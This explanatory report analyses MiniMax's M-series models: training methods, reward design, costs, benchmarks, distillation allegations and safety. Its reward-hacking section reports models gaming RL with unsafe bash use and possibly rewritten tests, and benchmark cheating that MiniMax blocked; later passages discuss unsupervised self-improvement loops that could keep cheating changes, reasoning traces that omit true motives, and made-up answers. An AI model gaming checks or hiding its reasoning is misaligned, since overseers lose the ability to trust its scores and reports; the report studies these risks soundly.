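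MiniMax did not invent interleaved thinking. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* (2025) announced a test version on 22 May, five months before M2, that let Claude alternate between reasoning and tool use. Anthropic's developer guide, *Extended thinking*, lists the setting that turns it on as "interleaved-thinking-2025-05-14". MiniMax's own post says that models other than Claude did not fully support the method, and links to Anthropic's guidance. MiniMax deserves credit for building the method into a model with open weights and for getting other companies' tools to work with it.

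### Training on real code

M2 first learned this way of working from recorded runs, then through reinforcement learning, again with CISPO. MiniMax took many of the coding tasks from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. To change a project there, a programmer submits a pull request, which describes the problem and contains the new code, often with tests. MiniMax collected accepted pull requests and used an agent to build a sealed environment where each program would run. The agent tried a setup, read the errors and tried again.

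MiniMax checks bug fixes with two sets of tests. One set fails on the old code and passes once the programmer's fix is in place. The other passes both before and after, and catches repairs that break something else. M2 has to write its own fix that passes both sets. MiniMax also makes new tasks out of old ones by adding more bugs, merging neighbouring changes, or asking the model to write a test that exposes the bug instead of fixing it. Complete applications rarely come with suitable tests, so a second agent opens the finished program in a browser, clicks through it and marks it against a checklist written by experts.

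The reward at each step has three parts:

$$r_t = \alpha\, r_t^{\text{process}} + \beta\, r_t^{\text{speed}} + r_t^{\text{perf}}$$

The last term rewards the result. The process term rewards well-structured reasoning and penalises faults such as a badly formatted tool call. The speed term compares the run's duration with a reference time, which encourages the model to do independent jobs in parallel. MiniMax has not published the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

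M1 gave every token in an answer the same credit. M2 gives each step credit only for rewards from that step onwards, minus a baseline. If the model makes a badly formatted tool call at step 40, the penalty does not count against step 41. MiniMax later reported that M2.5 finished SWE-bench Verified 37% faster than M2.1. The speed reward may well have contributed, but MiniMax has not tested it separately from the other changes.

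Some practice runs last seconds and others last hours. Training on whichever runs finished first would draw the early updates mostly from short, easy tasks, while using runs strictly in order would leave chips idle whenever one was slow. MiniMax's training system, Forge, takes finished runs in any order, but only from a moving window that covers about 30% of the queue. Because the input at each step of a run contains most of the input from the previous step, Forge also processes the shared part only once, which makes training up to 40 times faster without changing the result.

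The team first thought that training a model on enough different tools would prepare it for unfamiliar ones. MiniMax researcher Olive Song said in a talk published by The Cognitive Revolution that this worked only until the scaffold changed. The scaffold is the software that gives a model its tools, manages its context and runs its steps. MiniMax now varies the instructions, tool descriptions, message formats and tool responses during training. But Song said in January 2026 that open models still adapted to new environments less well than Claude.

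### Reward hacking

Reward hacking is a problem in agent training too. Song says that during reinforcement learning "the model tries its best to hack a lot of things". She mentions heavy use of bash, a program that runs typed commands, in ways that MiniMax's developers considered unsafe. She gives no specific example, but an agent with bash can delete files or, unless something stops it, rewrite the tests.

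MiniMax responds by having its own programmers watch the model work and judge its behaviour as well as its results. Song says they often see at once what is wrong with a run whose score has gone up. The check is sensible but hard to scale, because MiniMax trained M2.5 in hundreds of thousands of environments and a team of programmers can watch only a small fraction of the runs.

MiniMax's benchmark notes show some of the shortcuts it guards against. When it tested M2 on SWE-bench Verified, it removed the projects' version history, where an agent might have found the real fix. For a test in which M3 had to write a whole project from a description, MiniMax banned the model from downloading outside code and monitored its commands. It blocked commands it judged to be cheating and warned the model to follow the rules, but did not report how often this happened.

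Before each release, the team spends a week or two on larger safety tests and further alignment work. Song acknowledges that this doesn't control how people use the weights afterwards, and says, "I don't know how we fully handle that."

### M2.7 and its own development

In January 2026 Yan said the next breakthrough would be AI that does AI research. Later that year MiniMax presented M2.7 as a first step towards it. A researcher on the reinforcement-learning team discusses an idea with the model, which then searches the literature, prepares data, starts the experiment and monitors it. If something goes wrong, it reads the logs, repairs the code and adjusts the settings. According to *The MiniMax-M2 Series*, M2.7 handles 30% to 50% of the team's daily iteration workload. MiniMax does not explain how it measured this. If it counted steps in an experiment, the share of researchers' time saved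 could be far smaller, especially if the model does the routine steps.

MiniMax also had M2.7 improve a scaffold, the software around a model, for programming tasks. For more than 100 rounds, M2.7 studied failed runs, changed the scaffold's code, ran the tests again, and kept or reversed the change. According to MiniMax's launch post, it found better settings for how the model picks its words, more specific working instructions, and a way to detect when an agent is stuck in a loop. Performance on in-house tests rose by 30%. These are useful engineering improvements, but M2.7 did not change the model's weights. The 30% may also be too high, because some of the changes kept over so many rounds will have raised the score only by luck, and MiniMax does not mention checking the final version on fresh tests.

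The company also entered M2.7 in 22 machine-learning competitions from a public benchmark and gave it 24 hours to improve its entries. Over three attempts, it won medals in an average of 66.6% of the competitions, compared with 51.5% for M2.5. M3 later got the more open task of training four basic models in 12 hours without help. It scored 0.37, slightly behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 0.39 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 at 0.42. The Decoder notes that OpenAI had also used early versions of GPT-5.3 Codex to find bugs in that model's own training.

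People still set the goals for M2.7's research, review its output and make the major decisions. Between reviews, the model can continue with limited analysis by itself. The 100 rounds of work on the scaffold ran without anyone stepping in, and MiniMax expects later systems to handle data, training and evaluation "without human involvement". That would remove the programmers and researchers who now catch reward hacking. A loop that keeps every change that raises a score will also keep changes that raise it by cheating, unless somebody or something notices. MiniMax says M2.7's research software includes "safety guardrails" but does not describe them.

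## Do the cost and benchmark claims hold up in outside tests?

Yan's goals for cheap inference (running a trained model) have grown more ambitious since 2025. In the July 2025 keynote that MiniMax transcribed, he mainly wanted to make AI affordable. He said the cost of running leading models had fallen tenfold in a year and could fall tenfold again "in the next year or two", while total token use kept rising. By November 2026, 汤 reports, he also wanted cheap inference to pay for more post-training. On 6 December 2026, Yan told a company event in Shanghai that efficiency is a precondition for advancing towards the frontier, according to the Chinese financial newspaper 证券时报 (*闫俊杰：MiniMax已成为追求智能前沿的AI原生基建公司*).

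In its launch post for M4, which it released three days earlier, MiniMax says reinforcement learning and evaluation use 30–40% of its research and development compute. Even if all of that were inference, halving the compute it uses would free only 15–20% of the total. That would help with training, but it would not make up for a rival having several times as many chips.

### Has inference become ten times cheaper?

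Yan's forecast has until July 2027 to come true, but so far MiniMax's own flagship prices have risen. M2 cost $0.30 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens at launch. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, still lists M2 at those prices but now marks it as deprecated. M4 costs $0.80 and $3.10, about 2.6 times as much.

This doesn't refute the forecast, because M4 is a much better model and the fair comparison is between models of equal ability. M4 also uses 66 billion active parameters for each token, 6.7 times as many as M2, so the price per active parameter has fallen by about 60%. Before M4 came out, Artificial Analysis ranked M3.1 Flash first among MiniMax's models for intelligence, time per task and price. Yan predicted that new models would be both better and cheaper than the old ones, and this one was. It is much less clear whether the fall is anywhere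 near tenfold, and prices are a rough guide to costs when the seller is losing money.

His expectation about tokens seems more likely to hold up. M4 read 13.9 billion tokens and wrote 143 million to complete one set of tests, according to Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax-M4*.

Yan's keynote forecast about training costs has also held up badly. He said that models had hardly grown in a year and a half, and that he did not expect the cost of training a single model to rise much. M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters, 12 times as many as M2, and 6.7 times as many active parameters. Training it takes roughly 6.7 times the computation for each token of text, so M4 almost certainly cost far more to train than M2. In December, Yan said that a base model has to be large enough before it can solve more complex problems, as 证券时报 reports.

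### What a solved task costs

MiniMax launched M2 at "8% of the price of Claude Sonnet". Anthropic charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so 8% is the ratio of the output prices, while the ratio of the input prices is 10%. Agents use far more input tokens than output tokens, because each call resends the history. In the tests just mentioned, M4 used 97 input tokens for every output token.

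A task that used 200,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens would cost $0.084 with M2 ($0.06 for input and $0.024 for output) and $0.90 with Sonnet 4.5 ($0.60 for input and $0.30 for output).

M2 may well need more tokens than Sonnet, though. Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax M2 Benchmarks and Analysis* (2025) counted 120 million tokens for M2's run through its tests, tied with xAI's Grok 4 for the most of any model, and concluded that this reduced M2's price advantage. An attempt may also fail, and if the user retries after each failure, the cost per solved task is the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate. The table first doubles M2's tokens, then uses the models' SWE-bench Verified scores, 69.4% for M2 and 77.2% for Sonnet, as success rates. Both steps are assumptions, and the real figures will vary by type of work.

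| Calculation | M2 | Sonnet 4.5 | M2 as a share of Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of tokens | $0.084 | $0.90 | 9% |
| M2 uses twice as many tokens | $0.168 | $0.90 | 19% |
| The same, per solved task | $0.24 | $1.17 | 21% |

M2 is still about five times cheaper if checking an attempt costs nothing. That assumption is roughly true when a program can run tests, but quite wrong when a person has to read the result. Because Sonnet needs fewer attempts, it becomes the cheaper model if checking costs more than about $6.35 per attempt, which is a little over six minutes of work for a programmer who costs $60 an hour.

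Stored text also narrows the price gap between M2 and Sonnet 4.5. Companies often give a discount when an agent sends text that their servers have already processed. Artificial Analysis calculates a blended price of $0.39 per million tokens for M2, assuming seven stored input tokens for every two new ones and one output token. That figure implies that M2's stored text is charged at the full input price of $0.30. Anthropic's discount brought Sonnet 4.5's stored text down to $0.30 as well, so the same mix costs $2.31 on Sonnet, and M2's price is about 17% of that. MiniMax has since addressed this with M4, which has a 94% discount on stored text.

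MiniMax also promised nearly twice Sonnet's speed, at around 100 tokens per second. A model that generates tokens twice as fast saves no time if it needs twice as many.

### How good was M2?

In its own tests, Artificial Analysis gave M2 the highest score an open-weight model had reached on its Intelligence Index, which averages ten benchmarks. M2 scored 61, compared with 57 for DeepSeek-V3.2, 63 for Sonnet 4.5 and 69 for OpenAI's GPT-5. This supports MiniMax's claim to a place in the world's top five at the time. Artificial Analysis found M2 strongest at using tools and following instructions, and warned that it might do worse than other open models on some general tasks.

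*Open-Weights Coding Leader*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, compares M2's scores on individual tests:

| Test | What it measures | M2 | Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | fixing real software bugs | 69.4 | 77.2 | 74.9 |
| Terminal-Bench | working on a command line | 46.3 | 50.0 | 43.8 |
| τ²-Bench | customer support with tools | 77.2 | 84.7 | 80.1 |
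| IFBench | following instructions | 72 | 57 | 73 |

M2's figures for SWE-bench and τ²-Bench match the ones MiniMax published, so they are not independent confirmation. They also don't quite fit the launch post, which describes M2 as "very close" to the best foreign models in tool use and slightly behind them in programming. M2 trails Sonnet by almost the same margin on both benchmarks, 7.5 points on τ²-Bench and 7.8 on SWE-bench, where it fails about a third more often than Sonnet.

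In *MiniMax M2 & Agent*, the developer Simon Willison (2025) called M2 "a very promising model" but noted that MiniMax's own scores put it level with Claude Sonnet 4, the version before the one in the price comparison. His post is an early opinion, not a test.

MiniMax also produced M1's launch scores itself, and the outside tests of its training algorithm, CISPO, used other models. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) includes M1 in a timeline of key open-weight models and leaves out M2. M1's inclusion is a sign of its influence but not evidence that its scores are right.

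### Where the M-series stands now

The series did poorly for a time before M4. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) placed M3 level with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a benchmark of work from 44 occupations. But M3 scores only 19 on the current, much harder Intelligence Index, and 2% on Terminal-Bench 4.1. Yan has since admitted that M3 was not successful enough, and blames having only one department working on the language model.

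M4 scores 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, level with Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to IT之家's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026). It does better than Kimi at changing large code projects (33% against 25%) and worse on the command line (56% against 68%). The average task in the index costs $1.74 with M4, about half the $3.68 it costs with Kimi. These figures account for the number of tokens each model uses, so they are much better evidence than a comparison of list prices.

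M4 is also wordy and slow, like M2. In Artificial Analysis's tests, it used twice as many output tokens as the median model in its price class and took 16.9 minutes per task, against a median of 12.9. 有机大橘子 (2026), in *测了两天，简单来说一说MiniMax M4吧*, used M4 for two days and found that even a simple web page took at least ten minutes. M4 made a better skiing game than OpenAI's Sol but a worse one than Anthropic's Opus 5.5.

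有机大橘子 prematurely calls M4 the joint best open model. M4 remains closed until MiniMax releases the weights, which it has promised to do after safety evaluations. In a comparison of models with public weights on 3 December 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) still ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro first.

Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that a MiniMax model was among the five most used in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models. All five were Chinese and had open weights. However, the ranking is based on token counts, so a model that needs twice as many tokens for the same work can rank higher without doing more work.

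### The last 5%

When the investment manager Lawrence Burns visited Yan in December 2025, he left with the estimate that the best Chinese models had reached about 95% of the performance of the best American ones at a tenth of the cost. Burns recalled this in the November 2026 podcast and asked what had changed. 字母榜 reports that Yan gave no new percentage but said the last 5% might be much harder than the first 95%.

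"A tenth of the cost" was about right for M2's list prices in 2025, though not for the cost of a solved task. It describes the whole market in 2026 poorly. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found in September that the best open model was three points behind the closed leader at 60% of the price, and two points behind Anthropic's Fable 5 at 30% of the price.

Whether a model has "95% of the performance" of another depends on the scale. M2's 61 points were 97% of Sonnet 4.5's score but only 88% of GPT-5's. 汤 cites a gap of 2.7% from Stanford's 2026 AI Index, based on ratings of 1,503 for the best American model and 1,464 for the best Chinese one. The ratings come from Arena, where people choose between two models' answers. As with chess ratings, only the difference between them is meaningful. A 39-point lead means that people prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the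 time. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would cut the gap to 1.6%, even though people's preferences would be the same.

Time is a better measure. Raschka calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models, counting from when Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private questions. Companies can train towards public tests, and the questions can also leak into training data accidentally. Most of the tests in MiniMax's announcements are public, so its models are probably further behind the frontier than those results suggest.

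The leading models also keep improving. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* gives DeepSeek-V3 a combined score of 94.1 in December 2024, almost level with GPT-4o's 95.5, but GPT-4o was seven months old by then. Yan told the podcast that Chinese and American models had improved at about the same speed for three years. If that continues, the gap won't close. To catch up, MiniMax would have to improve faster than its American competitors, and Yan expects cheap post-training to make that possible.

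Mozilla's findings are more encouraging for Yan. It measured the length of tasks by how long they take a person, and found that the length models can handle doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. Closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could. At those rates open models would catch up in about 11 months, but small errors in either rate would change that estimate a lot, and open models' longer lag on private tests is another reason to doubt it.

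MiniMax gave M4 far more reinforcement learning, equivalent to 20% of the compute for its initial training, but also made it far larger. Outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed, so M4 is not a clean test of Yan's theory. 有机大橘子 reports that MiniMax wants to raise the 20% to 50%. In the same article, 有机大橘子 welcomes Anthropic's statement that it trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, less than outsiders had assumed. If frontier models need less compute than people thought, Chinese companies have a better chance of building one. But Anthropic's figure also means that American companies are efficient, and they have more chips. Yan therefore oversimplifies when he contrasts an American system built on capital with a Chinese one built on efficiency in the podcast.

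### Did MiniMax train on Claude's answers?

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused MiniMax and two other Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot, of secretly using Claude to train their own models. Training a model on a stronger model's answers is called distillation. Companies routinely do this with their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid competitors to do it with Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, nearly 80% of the total for the three companies, and describes a network of fraudulent accounts. MiniMax's requests were mostly about coding agents and tool use, abilities it advertises for M2. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

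Fortune (2026) wrote that Anthropic had accused the companies of violating corporate law, but Anthropic's post refers to its terms of service and its ban on access from China.

Anthropic is well placed to know, since it can see the traffic. It says it identified MiniMax from details of the requests and the infrastructure behind them, and that the timing matched MiniMax's public product plans. But it has not published the records that would let outsiders check. It is also a competitor, and it uses the allegation to argue for restrictions it already supported on chip exports to China.

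Anthropic does not name the model that MiniMax was training. MiniMax had released M2, M2.1 and M2.5 by then, and the description could fit any of them. MiniMax says in its technical report on the M2 series that some training data came from unnamed "strong teacher models". That is compatible with the allegation but doesn't confirm it, because the teachers could have been MiniMax's own models or other companies' open ones.

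Even if the allegation is true, it does not affect M2's running costs, because a model with 9.8 billion active parameters is cheap to run wherever its training data came from. It would matter much more for Yan's argument that constraints made his engineers efficient, because part of the saving would come from research that Anthropic had paid for. It would also help explain why the last 5% is hard, since a company can learn a great deal from a stronger model's answers but learns less from them once it has caught up.

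### Safety

The outside tests of M2 described here measured its ability and cost. They did not cover whether it helps people write malicious software or obeys harmful instructions hidden in a web page. The latter is a serious risk for an agent that reads the web and runs commands. MiniMax's report on the M2 series contains no safety evaluation either. The company tests models before release, according to Olive Song, but those tests are private, so outsiders cannot check them.

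*Open-Weights Coding Leader* points out that M2 has the advantage of letting users read its reasoning in full, while OpenAI and Anthropic hide or summarise their models' reasoning. This makes mistakes easier to trace. Reading the reasoning is a less reliable way to catch deliberate cheating, since a model may leave out what drove its decision.

There is some evidence on a milder problem, making things up. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that M2.5 answered slightly more factual questions correctly than M2.1, 25% against 22%, but made up so many more answers that it scored lower overall. M3, by contrast, attempted only 30.9% of the questions and got about half of those right.

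MiniMax published M2's weights at launch, but it is holding M4's back until its own staff and outside evaluators have tested the model. TrustList's *MiniMax M4*, an entry in a software directory, adds that MiniMax has reduced some of the public version's hacking abilities and will give a separate version only to approved security researchers. Once the weights are public, the reduction will protect people only if others can't easily train the abilities back in.
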